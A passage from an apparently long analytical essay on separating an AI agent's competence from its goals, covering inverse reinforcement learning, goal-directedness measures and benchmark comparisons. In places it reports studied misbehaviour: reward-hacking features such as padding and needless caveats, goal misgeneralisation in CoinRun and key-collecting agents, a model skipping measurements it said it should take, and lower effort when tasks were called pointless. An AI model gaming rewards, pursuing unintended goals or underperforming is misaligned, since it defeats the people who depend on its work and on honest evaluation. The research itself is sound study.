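| Fixed: produces π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing to measure, since every policy earns the same |

The steps-to-match count for the same CoinRun agent would vary just as widely with the choice of reward, from zero to the number of steps needed to copy the agent fully. Under R_π, a fresh system has to learn to copy every action the tested agent takes. Under −R_π no policy can do worse than the tested agent, and under zero reward all policies tie, so in both cases an untrained system matches it after zero steps.

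### Whether simplicity helps

All three pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits, applying p to R yields the policy in one short operation, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that produces the policy needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of the contrived pairs, so they are among the simplest that fit.

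A similar argument covers reversed goals. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only a few more symbols to write down. So a preference for simpler explanations gives almost no reason to think that an agent wants something rather than its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results above, assuming a reasonable programming language. To conclude that favouring simplicity misleads the observer, they also need the sensible explanation to be clearly more complex than the contrived ones. They conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments. A sensible account of a person has to record the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational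 also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. People have also long looked for a simple rule that separates human goals from human errors, without finding one.

This part of the argument is weaker. A sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because the policy is complicated too. For example, a delivery robot might search for the shortest route to an address. The shortest program for its behaviour across thousands of maps is very likely the search routine plus the address, since a list of every turn on every map would be enormous. The contrived pairs would have to contain the same routine plus a few extra instructions, so a preference for simplicity would slightly favour the sensible pair. Physicists still prefer simple laws even though physics has similarly contrived explanations, such as a law that everything happens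 exactly as it did.

One defence is that a sensible pair also implies how far each action falls short of the best one, so a program that produces both the policy and this information should be longer than one that produces the policy alone. This may be true of people, but it is not true of the robot, because its shortest program already contains the search routine and the goal.

It is hard to say how much a small difference in simplicity should count. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit of program, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and a different language can shift it by any fixed amount. Later observations cannot correct a bad choice of language when the explanations make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference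 uncertainty*, a forum post on the same problem, points out that the relative probability of two such theories never changes.

Armstrong and Mindermann are right that simplicity cannot reliably separate a system's skill from its goal, least of all a goal from its opposite. But they have not shown that the simplest explanation is usually wrong. It might well be right for a system with a clean internal division between search and target, and whether large neural networks have such a division is an empirical question.

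### Evidence from outside the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Friedl and colleagues prove a comparable limit for honesty. No training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

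Commenters on Mikulik's note pointed out that researchers can also prompt and fine-tune an AI system, and often know its training conditions. These sources of evidence don't all count equally against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The response to a new prompt is part of the policy, and their argument already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. Prompting is still useful in practice because no real observer has seen the complete policy, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same response to every prompt.

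Fine-tuning provides new evidence because it changes the network, and how quickly the behaviour changes depends on what is inside the network. Two networks with the same policy can therefore respond differently. If an agent that used to run past the coin learns to fetch it after very little tuning, it could probably navigate all along and only needed a new target. This inference assumes that so little tuning could not have taught navigation from scratch, which researchers can test by giving the same tuning to an untrained network.

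Knowing how a system was trained narrows the list of goals it might have. For the CoinRun agent, the plausible candidates are the coin and whatever always accompanied it in training. Such knowledge also counts against the perverse planner. When researchers run the same training procedure with many different rewards, the agents collect those rewards, at least on the training distribution, so it would be odd to describe one of them as a perfect failure at some opposite goal. This evidence does not prove what an agent pursues.

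### Wrong assumptions about the planner

IRL can recover what a measure of competence needs if the assumed planner is correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that, with a correct Boltzmann or maximal-causal-entropy planner and unlimited data, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The agent's mistakes help with this inference. If an agent never errs, its choices show only that A is better than B. If it chooses B 20% of the time, an observer who knows the planner's rationality parameter β can also infer how much better A is.

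The guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent was observed. For example, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes leaves the ranking intact if the average reward stays the same. That average depends on how likely each outcome is, so two reward functions that give the same ranking on ordinary floors may give different ones on icy floors.

An agent's real planner never exactly matches the assumed one. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which mismatches are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes planner f, but the agent uses planner g. The inference still succeeds if, for every reward, g acts as f would on some altered version of that reward that ranks policies the same way. A wrong value of β is therefore harmless. An agent with twice the assumed β behaves like an agent with the assumed β and doubled rewards, and doubling every reward does not change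 the ranking of policies.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge which outcomes an agent prefers. Suppose an agent chooses between an object worth 1 now and an object worth 2 in five steps, and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.8 per step. At the moment of choice, the later object is worth 2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.66 to the agent, so it usually takes the first one. An observer who knows everything else about the agent but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will solve 0.99⁵ × R ≈ 0.66 and wrongly conclude that the later object is worth only 0.69, less than the first. If the agent discounts steeply because it plans badly, the observer has mistaken a lack of skill for a lack of interest in the later object, and will overrate the agent's competence.

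Systematic errors generally distort inferences about an agent's preferences from its behaviour. The Boltzmann planner models mistakes as random, and as less likely the more reward they lose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when an agent keeps making the same mistake, the mistake looks like a preference.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measured how large such errors can get. They removed all differences between two reward functions that do not affect the ranking of policies, rescaled what was left to a common size, and measured the distance between the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically. Ordinary distance would not work because doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any incentive. They concluded that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

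Researchers who are unsure which planner a system uses can at least repeat the inference with several planners and keep the conclusions that hold under all of them. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using models from cognitive science to benchmark how robust learned rewards are to different assumptions about thinking.

### Recovering rewards from language models

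Language models offer a good test of IRL because researchers can choose the reward and then check whether the method recovers it. The usual set-up is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to score responses, and researchers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer reward functions from the behaviour of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They tuned each model to produce less toxic text, then trained a simple reward function to score the tuned model's outputs above the original's. The recovered reward functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

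The researchers then tuned new models with the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward had barely changed it.

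Joselowitz and colleagues had also sorted the examples beforehand, pairing non-toxic outputs of the tuned model with toxic outputs of the original, so the method did not have to identify toxicity as the relevant difference. It recovered a toxicity classifier, but not a unique one. Eight versions of the reward from different points in training did about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because users can pick the version that suits them. That makes sense for building a new model, but it does not help determine what the old one pursued.

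Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *IR³*. They tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, separately against each of five known reward models. Their method used only responses from the model before and after tuning. They trained a new reward network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contained four of the untuned model's responses to the same prompt.

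The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the detailed results it is the maximum.) When two responses were compared, the recovered and true rewards gave the higher score to the same response in 84% to 88% of cases. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of the original tuned models. The new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Models trained only to imitate the tuned model's responses won 38.5%.

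Beigi and colleagues also broke the recovered reward down into features and compared these with examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. For models that had learned to write at length, they found 22 suspicious features, including restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. This is close to what a researcher would want from an inferred behavioural objective, because it identifies something the model pursued that nobody intended to reward. But the diagnosis needed about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone had to know roughly what to look for.

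The method works as well as it does largely because Beigi and colleagues knew the planner. RLHF usually rewards high scores and penalises drifting away from the original model. The best possible policy under this combination has a known form:

π_tuned(y | x) = π_original(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

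R(x, y) = β · ln(π_tuned(y | x) / π_original(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

A response that became twice as likely through tuning therefore has a reward about 0.69β higher than one whose probability stayed the same.

This equation has a solution for almost any pair of models, and under that solution the tuned model always pursues R perfectly. This is the perfect planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's table, applied to the change in behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. If tuning had damaged the model's arithmetic, wrong sums would have become more likely, and the recovered reward would favour wrong sums. In these experiments, the recovered rewards agreed closely with the known reward models, which suggests that little damage of this kind affected them, but an auditor who does not know the reward cannot make this comparison.

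A reward function that people can read would make some of these failures easier to spot. For example, if it only listed the agent's own actions and gave each one point, a reader would see at once that it explained nothing. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search to improve those that best explain an expert's behaviour. They tested the method on simulated robots, the BabyAI grid world and Android phone tasks, so the language model was the tool and not the system under study.

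In the language-model experiments, Beigi and colleagues explained how tuning had changed a model's responses to the kind of prompt used for tuning. Measuring capability robustness would also require studying the model in conditions that training did not cover, where the training set-up no longer guarantees the form of the planner.

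## Testing whether behaviour serves a goal at all

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm returns some reward function for any recorded behaviour, even that of an agent that moves at random. A researcher therefore has to check that a goal explains the behaviour better than a simpler description does before asking how well the agent pursues that goal in new conditions. The formal tests draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

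### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule that maps observations directly to actions, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it optimises. A falling stone is a device, because a goal of reaching the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes an enormous list of numbers, while the goal of winning can be stated in a few words. A system can therefore count as an agent in this sense without planning.

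The test compares two predictions of a recorded trajectory τ:

1. List many possible devices d, give each a prior weight w_d, and average the probabilities they assign to the recorded actions: p_dev(τ) = Σ w_d · p(τ | d).
2. Do the same for a list of possible goals R: p_agt(τ) = Σ w_R · p(τ | R).
3. Treat the two kinds of description as equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

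Orseau and colleagues applied the test to a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the kind of cell ahead and the previous move, and their agents each had one balloon as a goal. They assumed that an agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise, and they averaged over all values of ε. If every step has exactly one best move out of four, and the agent takes it k times in T steps, the average works out as

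p(τ | R) = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k) · 3^(T−k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Over ten steps, this gives 1/11 for an agent that never errs and 1/4,455 for one that errs twice. Guessing at random would give any sequence a probability of about one in a million. The usual way to report such numbers is as a cost, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is 2.4, 8.4 and 13.9. A lower cost means a better prediction, and each unit is a factor of about 2.7.

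| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon by a clumsy route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The clumsy route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but a goal still predicted it about 100,000 times better than a reactive rule did, so the test can detect a goal even when the system pursues it badly. Guessing each of the random trajectory's 100 steps at random would give a negative log-likelihood of 100 · ln 4 ≈ 138.6, slightly better than either description. The result of "device" for this trajectory therefore means only that the devices predicted it slightly better than the goals did.

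### A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues use this test to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little reward on the intended objective and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. The same calculation gives each candidate behavioural objective R a probability proportional to w_R · p(τ | R).

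They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, with every accessible square as a possible goal. They generated four kinds of behaviour with hand-written rules rather than trained agents, so they knew the right verdict in advance.

| Behaviour | Cost as agent | Cost as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
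| Wanders, having memorised only one route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition separates the misgeneralising policy from the broken one, although both fail to reach the goal, but these cases are extreme. The misgeneralising policy always took a shortest path, while the broken one moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed its memorised route. Random guessing over 50 steps scores about 69.3, so the device description captured almost no pattern in the wandering. A trained agent that has lost half of its skill would fall between these cases, and the definition would still give only a yes or a no.

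A researcher could grade competence by reporting the best-fitting value of ε, the share of moves that were not optimal for the inferred goal. This measure would be crude, because it counts a harmless detour and a fall into a pit as one mistake each.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems made of several agents do not fit the framework naturally. The choice of prior can also change whether a system is classed as an agent or a device. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with a single goal and 30.3 as an agent that may change goals, where a lower score means a better fit. If the list of possible goals omits the agent's real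 one, skilful behaviour can look like a reflex.

The list of devices matters as much. If it includes every computable rule, some devices will contain a planner and a goal, and describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take long to compute. But the framework doesn't penalise agents for the time their planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent unless goals also carry an additional penalty. They accept that the answer depends on the observer. Anyone comparing two systems would have to use the same lists and weights for both.

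### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random choice as the only alternative to goal pursuit, instead of a list of devices, and gives a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a given reward function than by assuming it chooses at random.

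To avoid recognising only perfect agents, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of return that is possible in the environment. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When the agent can see the whole current situation, these are the soft-optimal policies, a form of Boltzmann planner that expects its own later choices to be noisy too. The parameter β sets the level of return, and a negative β favours the worst actions. The score is

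MEG_R(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/|A|) ) ],

where π is the policy under study, π_β is the soft-optimal policy, aₜ and sₜ are the action and situation at step t, and |A| is the number of available actions.

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy also does so 80% of the time, and it gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

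If the reward function is unknown, the researcher searches a class of reward functions for the one with the highest score. The search may miss that function, so in practice the score it finds is a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to cross from the top left to the top right without stepping off a cliff that runs along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each width:

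| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal, but the score for the true reward roughly halved as the goal grew. More policies succeed when the goal is wide, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The other score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its moves well.

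In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. At 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9.

### Why a goal-directedness score is not a skill score

For a known reward function, MEG depends on a policy only through its return. Under a soft-optimal policy, the log-probability of an action is β times the difference between the action's value and the situation's value. When these differences are added up over a run, the values of successive situations cancel on average. The formula then reduces to

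MEG_R(π) = max over β of [β · V(π) − C(β)],

where V(π) is the undiscounted return and C(β) depends on the environment and the reward function but not on the policy. Among policies that do better than random, a higher return always means a higher MEG. In a fixed environment with a fixed reward, MEG therefore ranks competent agents exactly as their returns do, and adds no information about which is more skilful.

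The score rises again as return falls below the random policy's. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score, but they omit the sign for simplicity. Measuring competence at a stated goal requires the sign.

Comparisons between tasks are less reliable still. If three of an agent's four possible actions lead to its goal, an agent that always reaches the goal scores ln 4 − ln 3 ≈ 0.29. If only one action leads there, an agent that chooses it 70% of the time scores higher, at about 0.45. Scores also add up over decisions, so a mouse that is right 80% of the time in four separate trials scores 0.77, more than a mouse that is always right scores in one trial.

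Nearly identical policies can also get very different scores, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Two agents that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the run in different parts of the environment. Each agent's score reflects the situations it visited, even though the two would act alike in almost any given situation.

A high maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score is good evidence that an agent's success was not accidental, but a low score can mean that the agent is clumsy, that its goal is easy, or that the researcher tested the wrong goal. The score is therefore more useful for deciding whether there is skilled behaviour to measure than for measuring the skill itself. If an agent in new conditions scores low for the intended objective but high for some other reward function, goal misgeneralisation is a plausible explanation. The reward functions considered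 must exclude those that reward the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy is optimal for some function of that kind. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

### Comparing ways of generating a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a test that does not require a researcher to identify any particular goal. They imagine two ways of generating a policy π₀. One picks actions at random, and the other draws a reward function at random and finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Goal-directedness is the ratio of the probabilities that each method would produce π₀:

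G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random actions).

Computing these probabilities directly would mean going through a huge number of reward functions. Xu and Rivera instead generate many policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from a random reward, then G = q / (1 − q), so q = 0.9 gives G = 9. In a stricter version, most situations or transitions carry no reward, which favours policies that plan further ahead.

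The test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten situations and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same situation. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed chose such actions less often and tended to keep more situations within reach.

The method resembles the agents-and-devices test, with random policies in place of devices, but it examines a whole policy instead of a recorded trajectory. It doesn't separate skill from purpose, because a policy that pursues one goal clumsily may not be close to optimal for any reward function. Since the random rewards are equally likely to be positive or negative, a policy that pursues the exact opposite of the intended objective gets the same score as one that pursues the objective itself.

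Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the idea to the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could largely distinguish these groups, even when the copies had been tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. Sparse feedback therefore leaves a detectable trace, but it is unclear whether the trace has anything to do with pursuing goals, because this kind of feedback is only analogous to sparse rewards.

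### Whole tasks and measured sub-skills

With language models, researchers can state the goal in the prompt and test separately the skills it requires. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return predicted from sub-skills − random return).

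A score of 1 means the model did as well as its measured skills allow, even if it did not do the task perfectly. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated those skills.

Their tasks involve stacking three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block repeatedly, with a random error each time whose standard deviation is 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations that added these errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With invented averages of 15 cm for random towers, 17.5 cm for simulated towers and 17 cm for the model's own towers, GD would be (17 − 15)/(17.5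 − 15) = 0.8.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most scored below 1, and none clearly reached 1 on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

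Low skill often occurred without low goal-directedness, and vice versa. No model was perfect at planning two towers of similar height and then building them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as expected from their sub-skills. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower that someone else had planned, yet it did no better than other models on the whole task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of each model.

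A rival explanation is that combining skills is itself a skill. Some loss comes from errors compounding across steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten only about 60% of the time. Everitt and colleagues' simulations account for this by carrying the sub-skill errors through to the final result, but they don't account for difficulty in fitting the steps together, which other researchers have found in many settings. A review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), reports that agents that satisfy most of the individual constraints in a planning task frequently fail the whole task. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models fail on composite tasks when the logical steps are intermixed.

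Everitt and colleagues say that the models nearly always had the right approach after a prompt warned them that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. The researchers also led Gemini models through the sub-tasks one by one in a single conversation. These models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation cannot fully explain the shortfall.

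However, one of their published transcripts fits the rival explanation better. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to build two towers from three blocks, making the lower tower as high as possible. It measured the blocks at about 6, 8.4 and 6 cm, then chose to put the tallest block on one of the others, so its lower tower was 5.8 cm high instead of 8.7 cm. More measurements would not have corrected that choice, because the ones it had were accurate enough to show that the tallest block should stand alone.

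Sub-skill tests measure effort as well as skill. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for a range of tasks. The ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the models' performance, as assessed by another model. This correlation is hard to interpret because the models may simply give higher ratings to tasks they can do. The experiments that changed the prompt but kept the task the same are more informative. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or that trying hard was pointless reliably lowered its performance, while encouragement had mixed effects. Everitt and colleagues found that encouragement raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's results but left them far below the level its sub-skills predicted. If a model also makes little effort on the sub-skill tests, researchers will underestimate its competence and overestimate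 its goal-directedness.

Newer models also lose marks in gathering evidence and finishing tasks. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 74.67 for the correctness and grounding of its output but 58.13 for completeness and quality of the finished work. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 67.04 and 34.93. Both scored about 62 for acquiring evidence. These scores are components of one overall assessment, so they do not show how well either model would gather evidence if that were its only task. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing capabilities separately, because it predicts agents' results from separate capability benchmarks. Adding scores for individual operations during the task improved the predictions, which suggests that the benchmarks alone do not measure everything that determines success.

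### Mistakes that follow from a wrong map

An agent can also fail while making good use of mistaken information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on grids presented as text maps. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Someone judging by behaviour alone might attribute this decline to weaker pursuit of the goal, but larger grids are also harder to navigate.

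The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, then checked the model's mistakes against the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since an open grid often has two equally good moves out of four. The reconstruction was also imperfect. The model's moves were optimal about 87% of the time on the true grid but only 82.5% of the time on the reconstructed one. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

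Other errors did look as if a different goal was influencing the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen a stronger version of this in an agent rewarded for opening chests. Keys were scarce in its training mazes. When they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting them before opening the last chests, even though it needed only half the keys.

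## When two systems count as equally competent

The steps-to-match procedure trains a fresh system until it does as well as the tested one, so it needs a rule for deciding when two systems are equally competent. A loose rule will count two systems as equal even if they differ sharply in the next set of conditions, while a strict rule will count them as unequal even if they differ only in habits unrelated to skill.

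### Equal return on one reward

The obvious rule is that two policies are equally competent if they collect the same average return under a given reward function in given conditions. Suppose two agents have to reach the exit of a maze. Agent A succeeds in 90% of cluttered mazes and 50% of open ones, and agent B does the reverse. (These numbers are invented.) Their overall success depends on the mix of mazes:

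| Share of cluttered mazes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 82% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 58% |

The agents tie only if the mix of test cases is exactly even. The training distribution supplies a natural mix for familiar conditions, but outside it there often isn't one, so whoever assembles the test also decides whether the agents count as equally competent.

In September 2026, two revisions to a performance index closed the gap between two leading language models, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* (2026), a Turkish news report. Artificial Analysis, the firm that compiles the index from many tests, made both revisions in about a week. GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 61 points to 66 before the revisions and by 55 to 57 after the first, and both models scored 53 after the second. The firm had removed a test that had become too easy for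 leading models and added others, including tests of terminal-based software work and workflow automation, where Astra was stronger. Fable 5.1 remained ahead in knowledge work and scientific computing.

The tied scores also didn't account for cost. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, mainly because Astra produced less output. With a fixed budget per task, the two models might not have tied.

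### Equal scores on every task

Comparing systems task by task removes the dependence on the mix. Under this rule, one system is at least as competent as another if it scores at least as high on every task, and the two are equal if all their scores match. This gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs, such as agents A and B, cannot be ranked. A third agent that solves 95% of cluttered mazes and 60% of open ones outranks A but cannot be ranked against B. Adding a task can undo a ranking but cannot create one for an unranked pair, so longer lists of tasks tend to leave fewer pairs ranked.

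Leading models provide examples of both outcomes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led all eight of Artificial Analysis's indices for different kinds of work, while several models below the top tier changed rank from one field to another. By November, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, led Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE, a programming test, but trailed it by 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. These scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

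A partial ordering can still rule out some models. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) describes a way to find the models that no other model beats on every objective, using as few human comparisons as possible. When the objectives were code, mathematics and instruction-following, three models remained.

Exact ties are rare in noisy tests, so researchers usually allow a tolerance. But approximate ties need not be transitive, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out. With a tolerance of 5 points, a score of 66 ties with 70, and 70 ties with 74, but 66 does not tie with 74. So if the same fresh system matches two tested systems, a researcher can't conclude from this that the two are equal.

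Two agents with equal scores on every task can still differ in skill within each task, because a task score is itself an average. Both might solve 90% of cluttered mazes, with one failing where the corridors are narrow and the other where they are long. Their relative scores then depend on the mix of corridors, just as they did on the mix of mazes.

### Putting every system on one scale

To rank every pair, researchers often assume that all the results reflect one underlying ability. The usual tool is item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives its simplest form:

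P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success, and one unit more ability raises the chance to 73%. Fitting the formula to many results gives each model a single number, even if the models answered different questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, similarly combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

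The formula assumes that the more able model has the better chance on every question. Agents A and B violate this assumption. To fit A's results, cluttered mazes would have to be about 2.2 units (ln 9) easier than open ones, but to fit B's, they would have to be harder by the same amount. The best fit to an even mix of the two gives both agents the same ability and predicts 70% success for both agents on both kinds of maze, which is off by 20 points in every case.

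*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further conditions. Once a model's ability is known, its success on one question must not help predict its success on another, and questions must work the same way for different groups of models. The scale also has no natural zero or unit, so researchers fix both by convention, and a two-point difference has no meaning outside that scale.

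Studies disagree about how well one scale fits language models. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that on each of four benchmarks, a single ordering of questions by difficulty suited 20 models, with stronger models solving roughly everything that weaker ones solved and more. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests this is because these models all learned mainly by predicting internet text. However, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* presents evidence for two distinct planning abilities. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a high average correlation between questions can mask several abilities, so such a correlation does not establish that one scale fits.

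Pooling results can also hide clear differences. When *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) split human preferences by language and task, the estimated chance that one model would beat another was near 0 or 1 much more often than when the preferences were split at random. Whether two models tie can depend on which tests are counted. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161 overall, but scored both at 161 when it counted only software tests.

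A single scale summarises similar models reasonably well on familiar kinds of question. It is riskier off-distribution, where the assumption that questions work the same way for every system is most likely to fail. For example, a scale with one ability does not fit the agent that learned BabyAI's grid world and then lost most of its shopping score.

### Identical choices

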